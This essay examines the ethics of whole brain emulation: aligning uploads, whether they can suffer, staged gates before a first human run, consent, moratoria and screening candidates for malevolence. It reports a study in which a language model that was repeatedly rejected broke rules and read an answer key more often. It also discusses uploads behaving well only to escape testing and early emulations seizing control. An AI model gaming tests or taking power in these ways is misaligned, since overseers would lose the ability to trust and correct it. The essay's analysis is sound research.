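A perfectly loyal emulation of a sadist would count as a complete success in the middle column. So it is possible to succeed at one task and fail at the other, although some tools help with both. Limits on self-modification, for example, could keep a kind upload kind as well as loyal.

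### Govern uploads, police them, or wait

Wyeth argues that governance is a separate problem that can be dealt with later. He expects that unaligned AI could kill everyone, and he thinks a plan to prevent that doesn't have to settle in advance how the survivors will govern themselves. He also argues that uploaded people would have familiar motives, and that humans have been governing people with those motives for thousands of years. Wyeth imagines that if governments paused the more dangerous kinds of AI research, emulated researchers could work on alignment at perhaps 100 times today's speed.

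But all that experience of government comes from governing people who can't copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than the police. The emulations who wrote the rules would also be among those the rules were meant to restrain.

Roger Dearnaley thinks Wyeth's order is backwards. In *3. Uploading*, part of a LessWrong series on ethics and AI, he argues that uploads are unaligned because humans are unaligned. Having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires. Stalin had human values, and people need locks because humans are not reliably good to each other. Dearnaley defines a properly aligned agent as one that has no selfish desires and wants only what is best for the people it serves, a standard that even devoted parents don't meet.

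Dearnaley adds that uploads would have advantages no criminal has had before, including speed, backups, copies and the ability to upgrade themselves. This leads to a race to upgrade, because someone who uploads early and raises her IQ to 1,000 is still helpless against a person with Stalin's morals who has reached 10,000. A dictator would not settle for a virtual palace full of virtual servants, because dictators want power over real people, and those who have made enough enemies cannot safely retire. Dearnaley thinks the only practical way to hold such a society together is a legal system run by aligned superintelligent AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Anyone who wanted the more dangerous digital abilities might have to give up mental privacy, accept close supervision, or let someone modify them to be more benevolent.

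Much of the conflict between Wyeth and Dearnaley comes from the word "aligned". Wyeth means that a copy is loyal to its original and Dearnaley means that an agent is good to everyone, so both could be right about whether uploads are aligned. They do disagree about whether uploads could police one another. Dearnaley's argument is strong if self-improvement is fast and the leader can stay ahead. It is much weaker if upgrades come slowly and spread to everyone, and nobody knows which is more likely.

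His remedy also requires someone to build an aligned superintelligence first, which Wyeth thinks nobody knows how to do without uploads. If both men are right about the dangers, neither technology can safely come first. An AI police force that served one government instead of everyone would also be an ideal tool for the ageless ruler.

Wei Dai wants to pause AI for at least several decades, probably enhance human intelligence, and make clear progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell when it is going well. He would build a philosophically very competent AI assistant only after these steps, to help with the rest. He favors waiting because people disagree deeply about what values are and whether anyone can be mistaken about them, and these disagreements look unlikely to end soon. A plan that assumes one answer without saying so could give enormous power to minds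 that have made a permanent mistake.

He found uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier". Power might corrupt them, or careful reflection might lead them to selfishness. He also expected political opposition to a group chosen for philosophical competence, and asked why the first uploads, once in power, would choose to upload anyone else. Wyeth admitted he couldn't guarantee that they would.

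Wyeth would welcome a long pause but doubts that anyone can sustain one, because controls on AI have to become stricter as computing gets cheaper. This serious objection also applies to his own proposal, since governing emulations will be just as hard as enforcing a pause once a home computer can run an emulation. Wei Dai's caution makes most sense during whatever pause governments can sustain.

### When making a mind safe means mistreating it

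One reader of Dearnaley's post suggested that if humanity were stuck on alignment, researchers could put an uploaded human in a laboratory and edit, monitor and control it until it was safe. The reader called this "pretty dystopian" but would accept it to save humanity.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), examines what such a programme would involve by imagining a company in 2080 that makes an emulation called Emma and aligns her through trial and error. Her mind spends millions of subjective years in confusion before it becomes coherent. The company then tests and corrects her goals for another 10 million subjective years, in just under two years of clock time. At human speed, that would take more than five million emulations running at once and, on Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates, over 20 billion of today's processors. Bradley and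 Saad say that Emma's story, a thought experiment, isn't a forecast.

They find ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her: creating her for such a purpose, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her thoughts, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her a political voice. Anyone who aligns a mind that matters morally has to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, and show that there are no others. Destruction, suffering and deception matter most for testing uploads.

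The company faces a charge of destruction because it deletes copies of Emma that make undesirable choices. It might claim self-defence, but many of those copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and the company created whatever danger the others posed. Examiners who ran copies of a candidate through staged temptations would face the same charge if they deleted the copies afterwards. They could store the copies instead, but Bradley and Saad point out that backups increase the number of minds to which the company has obligations, and someone still has to decide what finally happens to them.

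The company punishes Emma by inducing stress and fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. Its tests also cause suffering, because it makes her live through betrayal and bereavement to find out whether her good behaviour survives them. To learn whether a candidate stays kind when grieving, an examiner would likewise have to make a copy of the candidate grieve. In *Digital suffering*, the same two philosophers had proposed monitoring emulations and keeping them out of harmful states. They now stress how hard this would be while a mind is still far from any normal human condition, and note that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

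The tests have to deceive the emulation, because one that knows it is in a laboratory could behave well just to get out, as a prisoner might. So the company repeatedly lets Emma believe she has escaped into the real world and watches what she does. After releasing her, it might keep her unsure whether the tests have ended.

For Wyeth's kind of upload, careful selection reduces the conflict between safety and decent treatment but does not remove it. Emma is a composite of thousands of brain scans rather than a copy of one person, so her makers have to form her values almost from nothing. A faithful copy of a well-chosen person would already have formed values and need far less reshaping, which makes the charge of brainwashing much weaker. The copy could also have consented, at least in part. Emma can't agree beforehand to the process that gives her the ability to agree, but a volunteer could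 accept before the scan that examiners would deceive her copies, much as people do in some psychology experiments. Unlike the participants in those experiments, however, a copy that changed its mind could not leave.

Bradley and Saad consider two defences the company might offer. The first is that it could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering. They answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that having backed a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. The happiness of later Emmas also can't repair what the company did to earlier ones. The second defence is that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear, and the leader has a special duty not to start it.

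They think doubt about whether emulations are conscious doesn't excuse the company either, because even a 1 per cent chance of consciousness would be too high given the number of lifetimes involved. But they don't say that ethical alignment is impossible, or even unlikely. They tentatively suggest several remedies, including a tax on using AI systems. The tax would be higher for systems that show more signs that they can be harmed, and would also rise with how badly the owner would be treating the system if it could be harmed.

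Others see less conflict between safety and welfare. According to a forum post, *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, Shulman argued in a podcast interview that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI systems' own welfare. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports the view that the two concerns are likely to conflict, but also the suggestion that contract and property rights for AI systems could serve both.

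Some experimental evidence also suggests that bad treatment can make a system less safe. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model. The model then showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often, including a 38 percentage point rise in how often it read an answer key. Further training on its own narrated solutions reduced both effects. The results are preliminary and don't show that the model felt anything. But if a language model behaves worse after rejection, it would be surprising if a copied human brain stayed trustworthy through years of staged betrayals.

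### Minds that stop being human

A copy that starts out faithful to the original person may not stay that way. One of Wyeth's commenters said that his values differ from those he held ten years ago, and he expected a faster copy to diverge sooner. At 1,000 times human speed, ten subjective years take less than four days. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly because people judge the change by their current values, and he could imagine finding himself horrifying after a few hundred years. Wyeth concedes much of this in his own account of drift, since he suspects that strong sufficiency eventually decays into weak sufficiency or worse.

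*Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that human motives might not survive in such an alien environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with.

Deliberate changes could go much further. Wyeth thinks an emulation can safely write software tools for itself when it understands why they work. He doubts such tools would be enough to keep up with AI built in other ways, so emulations would also have to make themselves more rational. Nobody yet knows how they could do that without changing their values. Forbidding them to try might be safer, but Bradley and Saad count restricting a mind's ability to improve itself as a form of stunting.

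The commenter who had met the amoral executive also described two rivals, one that uses only uploaded humans and one that builds minds from the ground up. The second gives up any resemblance to a human brain in return for intelligence. Its minds have a working memory of a million items instead of about seven, and they can split into several personalities and merge again. The example raises the question of which rival would win.

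Wyeth suggested that regulators could put the reckless builder out of business, that emulations might learn to improve themselves safely with almost no sacrifice, or that a small team of early emulations might take decisive action to end the danger. "Basically, I think this is something our emulations can figure out," he wrote. That may be true, but it leaves the hardest decisions to whoever is uploaded first, and a small team that could stop every rival could also rule everyone else.

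If other forms of AI eventually outperform emulations, uploading people first would mean going through two dangerous transitions instead of one, and 80,000 Hours warns that this could raise the total risk. The second transition would also bring AIs that might suffer but aren't modeled on human brains. Screening the people to be uploaded would not protect them, and a law that covered only copies of people would let the owners of these AIs treat them however they liked.

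## Deciding when the first human may be emulated

Whoever runs the first human emulation will be experimenting on something that may be able to suffer. Nobody has published a complete set of conditions for doing this, but philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed some. Their proposals suggest working in stages, starting with small animals, then mammals, then models of parts of the human brain, and only then a whole person. A team would have to show certain results at each stage before going further.

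Carboncopies wants people to settle who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing before the technology matures. Bradley and Saad give a good reason to begin now. Useful emulations are still a long way off, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests.

### Whether an emulation can suffer

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a well-known argument that emulations would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with electronic parts until her whole brain is electronic. Each part responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so she behaves as before and still says that she is conscious.

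Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, at some point she might have seen only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that a full upload would be conscious too.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind from brain damage but insist they can see. But the woman in Chalmers's example has no brain damage and thinks as well as she ever did. A more serious limitation is that his argument covers only exact functional copies, and the first emulations will be far from exact.

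The main objection is that simulating something doesn't necessarily produce it. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, so a simulated brain might not feel pain. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts affect one another, and he thinks the same is true of consciousness. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

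*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* defends a version of the biological view in which life is the necessary physical sign of consciousness. It presents a thought experiment in which someone must unplug either a pleading AI or a silent premature baby because there are only enough resources to keep one going.

Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone probably won't settle the matter, and that people may have to build a human emulation and ask whether it is in pain. But its answer wouldn't settle the matter either, because an accurate copy would have the same wiring that makes the original say "I'm conscious", and would say so whether or not it was true.

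This uncertainty is a reason for caution, because ignoring an emulation that can feel could mean torturing a person, which is much worse than wasting time and computing on protecting one that feels nothing. The example of the premature baby shows that protection can't be unlimited, but a laboratory deciding whether to start an emulation faces no such emergency, since it can wait.

### Animals come first

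Sandberg began thinking about this when he turned off his office computer one evening and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the floor, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for emulated animals. People should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is. The rule is practical because a laboratory can follow it without a theory of consciousness, and committees that review experiments on live mice could also review experiments on emulated ones.

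The rule also has the same gaps as existing animal protections. The main American animal welfare law does not cover rats and mice bred for research, and few countries regulate experiments on insects. Committees often limit how many animals a study may use, but they would need a new way of counting once a laboratory could copy one emulated mouse a million times.

MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* treats Sandberg's reasoning as a reductio ad absurdum. It argues that if concern for suffering leads to enforceable rights for software, people should doubt the case for animal rights. This argument will persuade only readers who already find rights for software absurd.

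Sandberg also suggests giving emulated animals simulated painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Software could block a pain signal precisely, without a drug's side effects. In an article on MacSurfer, he says it might be possible to make such painkillers far better than real ones. According to the article, anyone who knows enough to build a digital brain capable of suffering should also know enough to bypass its pain centres.

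Emulation is attractive because engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, but this means they might reproduce suffering long before they can find it in the code and remove it. Painkillers also do little for fear or confusion. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that a system could keep the useful functions of pain without any suffering. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves, though engineers could make a simulated body much harder to hurt.

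Painkillers complicate testing as well, because a drugged emulation won't behave like an undrugged mouse. Researchers should compare it with live mice on the equivalent drug, which would also show whether the simulated drug works as intended.

*The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) expected insect emulation to be feasible within 20 years, and saw it as an early chance to write guidelines for handling emulated minds. It warned that people could far too easily dismiss a human emulation as nonhuman and subject it to painful experiments. Insects are a sensible place to start because their brains are small, mistakes probably matter less, and researchers can compare the emulation's neural activity with a living animal's.

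With mammals, a team should also show that its method preserves an individual. It could teach a mouse a maze, scan the mouse, and test whether the emulation remembers the route. The method should then work on new animals without retuning, because the gates are meant to prevent trial and error on a human.

Showing that emulation rarely fails would take many animals. If 20 emulated mice in a row turn out healthy, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 successes in a row, and even those would not reveal faults that appear only in human brains.

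### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Sandberg's rule covers how a laboratory should treat an emulation, but not how to find out what it feels. Bradley and Saad try to fill that gap by proposing that people create only digital minds they can monitor. They call this approach Access, Monitor, Prevent, where "access" means being able to work out a mind's experiences from how it functions.

To gain access, engineers start from a conscious, rational adult who has no mental illness and is not on drugs. They ask whether someone could turn her brain into the emulation through small replacements, none larger than a tenth of the system, without changing how the system functions. The emulation passes if this is possible in principle, even if nobody carries it out.

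Passing matters because of another argument from Chalmers, "dancing qualia". Suppose the woman sees an apple as red and the emulation sees it as green. Ten replacements would be enough to get from her experience to the emulation's, so at least one must noticeably change the colour. If engineers swapped that part back and forth, the apple would keep changing colour for her while she reported that nothing was happening. Bradley and Saad think a rational mind couldn't miss this, so the emulation's experiences must be broadly like hers. The match need not be exact, as long as a state that is comfortable for her is not agony for the emulation.

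Once they have access, engineers monitor the emulation for whatever accompanies suffering in people, including complaints, behaviour and patterns of brain activity. They prevent suffering by keeping the emulation out of those states, either by shielding it from harmful stimuli or by changing how it processes them. But they can't remove its pain centre, although Sandberg's proposal would allow this, because the emulation would no longer function like a normal human and they would lose their grounds for knowing what it feels. Bradley and Saad consider relaxing the rule so that the starting point could be a person on morphine, which would allow simulated painkillers.

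Engineers would have to find out how much biological detail affects behaviour, and check that each simulated neuron responds like the real one to every input it is likely to receive. The strategy forbids building the emulation until these tests have been passed. Engineers would also need a catalogue of the brain activity that indicates suffering in people, which neuroscientists have only begun to compile. And they would have to react quickly, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would spend about 17 subjective minutes in pain if the monitoring software took one second to respond.

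The strategy works only for minds that function like a normal adult's. A botched emulation doesn't function that way, so nobody could confidently infer its experiences from its activity. Bradley and Saad also leave animals for later work. Their test is good for deciding whether a design is ready for a human, but it helps little once a run has gone wrong.

### Models of parts of a human brain

In the thought experiment about Emma, the company emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, then goes straight to a human, expecting to correct faults by trial and error. Models of parts of the human brain could reveal some of those faults without putting a whole person at risk.

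Surgeons sometimes remove healthy brain tissue to reach a tumour, and laboratories can keep slices of it alive long enough to record their activity. A team could model a slice, predict how it will respond to a drug, and then give the real slice the drug. For larger areas, the team could compare its model with recordings from epilepsy patients who have electrodes in their brains. These tests would show whether rules learned from animals hold for human neurons, but they can't show that all the parts of an emulated brain will work together.

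A large enough fragment of an emulated brain might feel something even without a body or a voice, and nobody knows how large it would have to be. Keeping these fragments small and running them briefly would be safer.

No regulator has adopted a scheme of this kind, but the gates could look like this:

| Gate | What the team must show | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Small animals | The model predicts activity and behaviour that nobody used to tune it | Abnormal activity that nobody can explain |
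| Mammals | Emulations keep what individual animals had learned, and new ones work the first time | Distress that simulated drugs don't relieve |
| Parts of a human brain | Models predict how living human tissue responds to new inputs and drugs | Sustained activity like that of a waking brain |
| First human run | Monitoring works, the volunteer has consented, and there is money for long-term care | Pain, seizures, severe confusion, or no way to communicate |

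### How a first human run could fail

A small error in an emulation's balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that quiet them could cause seizures. Sandberg thinks wildly abnormal activity would show that a simulation is nowhere near a working brain. He thinks a seizure would also suggest that the emulation isn't conscious, but would be closer to something worrying. The medical evidence only partly supports him. People usually lose consciousness when a seizure involves the whole brain, but they can stay awake and feel intense fear when it involves only one area.

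An emulation could feel pain without any injury. Amputees often feel pain in a missing limb, and an emulation with a crude simulated body might feel similar pain all over.

It could also wake up deeply confused. Bradley and Saad imagine that Emma, before her mind becomes coherent, is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, with emotions and sensations that don't fit together. Emma is a composite, so a copy of one person should be less confused. But a bad enough scan or a wrong setting could leave the copy in much the same state.

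Perhaps the worst outcome is a mind that is awake and suffering but can't say so because a fault affects its speech or movement. In a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg warned that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes.

Doctors have faced a similar problem with patients who seem unresponsive. They ask the patient to imagine playing tennis and look for the matching brain activity, and some patients turn out to be aware. Researchers could try this with an emulation, whose activity they could observe much better than a patient's. But the test works only if the emulation can hear and understand the request, so a negative result would not show that it is unaware.

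io9 also quotes the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants that scientists deliberately create with mental impairments in order to study them. No ethics committee would approve such a project, he argues, and the machines would have nobody to represent them on the committee. His comparison is a strong argument against developing human emulations by trial and error. It has less force against a team that has already emulated hundreds of healthy mammals, but some risk of creating an impaired person would remain.

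### When to stop, and what happens to the mind

Large drug trials often set their stopping rules in advance and have an independent board monitor the results. The first human emulation needs both, because a company that has spent billions on it will be tempted to explain away bad signs. The board should be able to pause the emulation without the company's permission.

The safest way to start would be to run one copy slowly for a few subjective seconds. At 1/120 of human speed, the rate of Fudan University's simplified human-scale model, a subjective minute takes two hours. Software could pause the run as soon as it detects a warning sign, and the team could study the records before allowing a longer run.

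Pausing an emulation seems to do little harm in itself, but never resuming it amounts to death. An emulation that resumes later would notice no gap, much like a patient waking from an anaesthetic, though its friends may have aged or died.

A team might also be tempted to leave a damaged emulation paused, because storing it costs far less than running it. On the earlier estimate, just holding a human emulation in memory takes about 4,500 to 9,000 processors. If each rents for $3 an hour, caring for one damaged person costs about $120–240 million a year. Storing the same data at $20 a terabyte a month costs $300,000–600,000 a year. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg worrying about a growing number of emulation "patients" whom nobody can cure and nobody may switch off. A team should therefore set aside money for care and repair before it begins.

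Deleting a damaged emulation is harder to judge. Death usually ends someone's experience and identity for good, and it may involve suffering. Sandberg points out that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which they are restored from a backup and lose only the memories made since that backup. Ending a run after ten subjective minutes and restarting it from the beginning would be a partial death. But if the fault lies in the scan, the restored mind will have it too, and a heavily repaired mind may be a different person.

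*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, because it deprives everyone else of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. This argument avoids the question of consciousness, but it doesn't protect a copy that has a backup but is in pain. If that copy can feel, stopping the pain comes first, and the legal status of deletion is a separate matter. The team should pause the copy at once and keep its saved state while others decide whether it can be repaired.

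### What a volunteer can agree to

Sandberg compares scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success", because it would destroy the volunteer's brain. Whether the volunteer survives depends partly on the technology and partly on what it takes to remain the same person.

Chalmers sets out the worry with a man called Dave, whose brain stays intact after a scan. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and it seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, why would killing BioDave turn DigiDave into Dave? One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if there is no BioDave. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards thinking people could survive uploading, but he is unsure enough that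 he would hesitate to do it.

An honest consent form would therefore have to say that the volunteer may die, and that someone else may wake up with her memories. She can agree to that risk, to research on her brain, and to having the emulation stopped early. Her agreement can't bind the emulation in the same way, because the emulation may be a new person who never agreed to anything, and even if she is the same person, she keeps the right of any research subject to withdraw.

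*Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the technology think tank IEET, suggests that an ethics committee consent on behalf of a future "mindclone". It argues that nobody can consent to being born, so someone else has to decide and must avoid intentionally harming the newcomer. A committee would be useful, especially if it is independent of the company creating the emulation, but its approval should lapse once the emulation can speak for itself.

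The volunteer could also leave instructions, similar to a living will, for what to do if the emulation can't communicate, such as how long to attempt repairs before pausing it. An emulation that can communicate should be able to pause itself and overrule the volunteer's instructions, including any promise to stay in the experiment.

The rules for human trials would make destructive scanning of a healthy person very hard to justify. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable the subject, except perhaps when the researchers are also subjects. Scanning someone after a natural death avoids this problem, but brain tissue deteriorates quickly, so a delay could damage the emulation. Where assisted dying is legal, a dying volunteer might agree to an earlier scan. But patients in early cancer trials often mistake research for treatment,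 and dying people could easily see a first upload as a rescue.

Drug trials also show that success in animals can be badly misleading. In 2006, six healthy men in London took an antibody called TGN1412 within minutes of one another. Animal tests had shown no serious problems, but all six men suffered organ failure. They survived, and regulators then pressed researchers to stagger first doses. A team with a new emulation should likewise run one copy and wait before starting more, even if making copies is easy.

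Emulations might later volunteer for dangerous experiments, expecting someone to delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. The deleted copy would still have felt the pain, even though the backup would not remember it. Current research ethics treats some experiments as unacceptable even when the subject is willing, but Sandberg notes that views of acceptable risk have changed before.

### Whether to ban the attempt

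In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a sudden and enormous increase in conscious suffering. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary of his argument, says it has deep implications for whole brain emulation.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his case rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. That objection is harder to make about emulations than about other AI, because an emulation copies the brain, the organ people suffer with.

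*We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anyone may now create a sentient program and treat it however they like. It supports a ban for at least some decades, mainly because governments can lift a ban later, whereas an industry that already makes money is very hard to stop, as factory farming shows. It cites a Sentience Institute survey in which 69 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs, though that question wasn't about copying people.

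The essay also discusses the drawbacks of a ban. If only careful laboratories obey it, the least careful will create the first artificial minds. A company that suspects it has created a mind illegally might hide the fact instead of helping the mind. As a fallback, the essay proposes banning only artificial suffering, so that no artificial mind spends any time in a state worse than neutral. No first run of a human emulation could guarantee that, so for emulations the fallback would amount to a complete ban.

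Metzinger's moratorium could become a system of gates, because he wants researchers to refine it gradually using evidence. The two approaches differ mainly in how they would get that evidence. His ban would probably stop work on emulated mice, and perhaps on flies, since researchers would knowingly risk creating consciousness in both, but without those experiments nobody could learn whether the method is safe enough for people. The better policy is to ban whole-brain human runs now, license animal work under Sandberg's rule, and lift the ban only when a team has passed the earlier gates. The ban should not end on a fixed date such as 2050, because the evidence could be ready long before then or still be missing.

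The strongest argument for hurrying is that about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million over a ten-year delay. But the first uploads would save very few of them, because scanning one human brain might cost $200–280 billion even on optimistic assumptions. On the pessimistic view of identity, an upload is not the original person, so scanning would save nobody.

Brain preservation could reduce the harm done by delaying the first human emulation. Someone who is dying now could have her brain chemically fixed and stored until emulation is ready, if fixation keeps enough of what makes her who she is, which nobody has shown. Research on preservation would therefore do more for people who are dying today than a rushed first emulation, and it could go ahead without creating any new minds.

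## Screening individual candidates

If nobody sets rules, the first uploaded people will be those who can pay, those who are dying, those whose brains a company already stores, or those an employer wants to copy. None of this has much to do with whether someone is kind. Several writers have therefore proposed screening each candidate before the scan and rejecting some. Whether this would work depends on who applies, what examiners look for, and how easily a dangerous person can fool them.

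### Who would come forward

Hardly anyone could pay $200 billion or more to be scanned, so a government or a large company would probably pay and choose whose brain to scan. Regulators can supervise a handful of sponsors much more easily than thousands of private buyers. Screening will become harder to enforce as the price falls and more people can buy their own scans.

Dying people have the least to lose from a procedure that destroys the brain. Fortune (2018) describes how Nectome, a start-up that wants to preserve brains and their memories, planned to offer its service to terminally ill patients. Staff would connect a patient to life support, give her an anaesthetic and pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of her neck, which would kill her. Nectome has since concluded that it can start after death, but only within about twelve minutes, so clients have to schedule the procedure alongside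 medical aid in dying. According to Compassion & Choices (2026), an American group that campaigns for aid in dying, 13 states and the District of Columbia now allow it for mentally capable, terminally ill adults. About a third of Americans live in those places.

A dying candidate may not live long enough for a thorough check, which would take months. A sponsor could preserve her brain first and decide later whether to emulate it, while her friends and colleagues are still alive to answer questions.

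Other candidates are already in storage. Cryonics companies freeze people who have died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, the Cryonics Institute in Michigan holds more than 250 people and charges $28,000–45,000, so its clients need not be rich. Some customers are young and healthy. Fortune (2024) profiles a 24-year-old technology worker in Berlin who has signed up with a local company, Tomorrow Biostasis. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was one of about 25 people on Nectome's waiting list in 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*.

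It is doubtful whether the brains already in storage are intact enough to emulate, and nobody can interview the people they came from. But preservation companies could ask new clients to leave evidence of their character, such as recorded interviews, references, and permission to search their records. A client who signs up at 24 may live another sixty years, giving others time to see how she behaves.

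The odds will also affect who applies. *Afterlife* describes a survey of more than 300 American doctors, whose median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under the right conditions keeps enough information for future revival. A dying person could sensibly accept those odds. A healthy person who gave up several decades of life for them would need an unusual reason, such as devotion to science, terror of death, or a wish to be the first mind that can copy itself. Examiners should worry most about the last motive.

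Employers would look for a different kind of person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, to supply the brains for a whole emulation economy, and most of them to be among the most productive people alive. Some might be children. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, a set of notes on Hanson's predictions, points out that children might adapt more easily to life as emulations. If so, ruthless countries would gain an advantage, and so would the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely than other children to be psychopathic themselves. A screening scheme should exclude children because they can't consent and nobody can yet tell what kind of adults they will become.

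### Whether uploading appeals to manipulative people

Writers on AI risk had predicted for some years that callous people would be unusually keen to upload themselves. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction in an online survey of 1,007 native English speakers, about 60 per cent of whom had a university degree.

The participants filled in a questionnaire on three personality traits: Machiavellianism (a calculating readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy and narcissism. They also judged twelve moral dilemmas, most of which asked whether it was acceptable to kill or injure one person to save several others. Then they read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one at a time and copy their functions to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants answered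 nine questions about whether he had acted rightly, including whether the law should allow this and whether he deserved punishment.

People who scored higher on Machiavellianism approved of the upload slightly more (a correlation of 0.18), as did people who scored higher on psychopathy (0.15). Narcissism had almost no correlation with approval (−0.01). Approval correlated more strongly with two other measures, rising with willingness to sacrifice one person for several (0.26) and falling with how easily sex disgusted the participant (−0.32).

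The link with Machiavellianism needs careful handling because this headline result came from exploring the data. Before collecting any data, the team had registered a prediction about psychopathy, but that link was weak and vanished when they simplified their statistical model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism and found that the model fitted better. They explain that psychopathic people want quick rewards, while Machiavellian people plan ahead and might see uploading as a way to gain power over others. That makes sense, but they thought of it afterwards. The paper calls the association strong, yet the correlation on the raw scores is 0.18, which means that differences in Machiavellianism account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in approval.

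The survey also asked about the scientist's morals rather than whether participants wanted to do what he did. A tolerant person may approve of things she would never do, and a schemer who wants the technology may prefer that nobody else gets it. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were probably more curious and open-minded than most people, and suggest repeating the study with committed enthusiasts for human enhancement, who are much more similar to likely volunteers.

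Even so, a weak correlation can matter at the extremes. Suppose approval perfectly predicts who volunteers, and approval and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve. If the most approving tenth of the population applied, people in the top 1 per cent for Machiavellianism would make up about 2 per cent of applicants, or about 3 per cent if only the most approving hundredth applied. The survey therefore supports at most a doubling or tripling of their share. The real effect could be larger, because volunteers might gain enormous power, whereas survey participants received four euros.

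Fear of death and religious belief would also affect who is in the candidate pool. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues note in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* that people who fear death tend to approve of uploading, while religious people may be less inclined to. Neither tendency makes anyone dangerous, but a pool made up mostly of non-religious people who fear death would not be representative of humanity.

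### What to look for

The most developed proposal is to screen out malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that screening the first people uploaded would be crucial because they would have so much power to shape what follows. They define malevolence as very high levels of at least some of the four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people deceive and manipulate others for their own gain. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and need constant admiration. Psychopaths are bold, impulsive and callous, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy causing pain. Mild forms of these traits are common, such as flattering a boss or enjoying a rival's embarrassment, but Althaus and Baumann are worried about the few people who would enjoy watching someone being tortured or would kill a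 friend to stay in power.

Malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and have no established treatment, so a sponsor can't count on reforming a candidate who has them.

Althaus and Baumann's main evidence is historical. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits to an extreme degree, and were responsible for several of the worst atrocities on record. But historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and war, revolution and ideology may explain more of the harm than personality does. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideologies have probably had a bigger effect on history, but reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared much of Stalin's ideology and did far less damage. The comparison is imperfect because they inherited a different country from the one Stalin took over. Personality should matter more for an emulated ruler with an army of his own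 copies, since he would depend much less on a party or a movement.

Keeping malevolent people out of the first group would restrain only the uploads. It would not stop a biological sadist from stealing an upload's saved state, and it would do little about falling wages or the treatment of workers as disposable. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination.

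In his exchange with Wei Dai, Wyeth suggested that sponsors could instead, if necessary, choose the first few batches for philosophical competence, so that a mistake about values would not become permanent. He didn't define the term, but it presumably means reasoning well about what is worth wanting and noticing when an argument has gone wrong. A kind person without this ability could do immense harm. For example, Caplan is sure that emulations would feel nothing. If he is wrong, a kind ruler who agreed with him would allow emulations to be abused.

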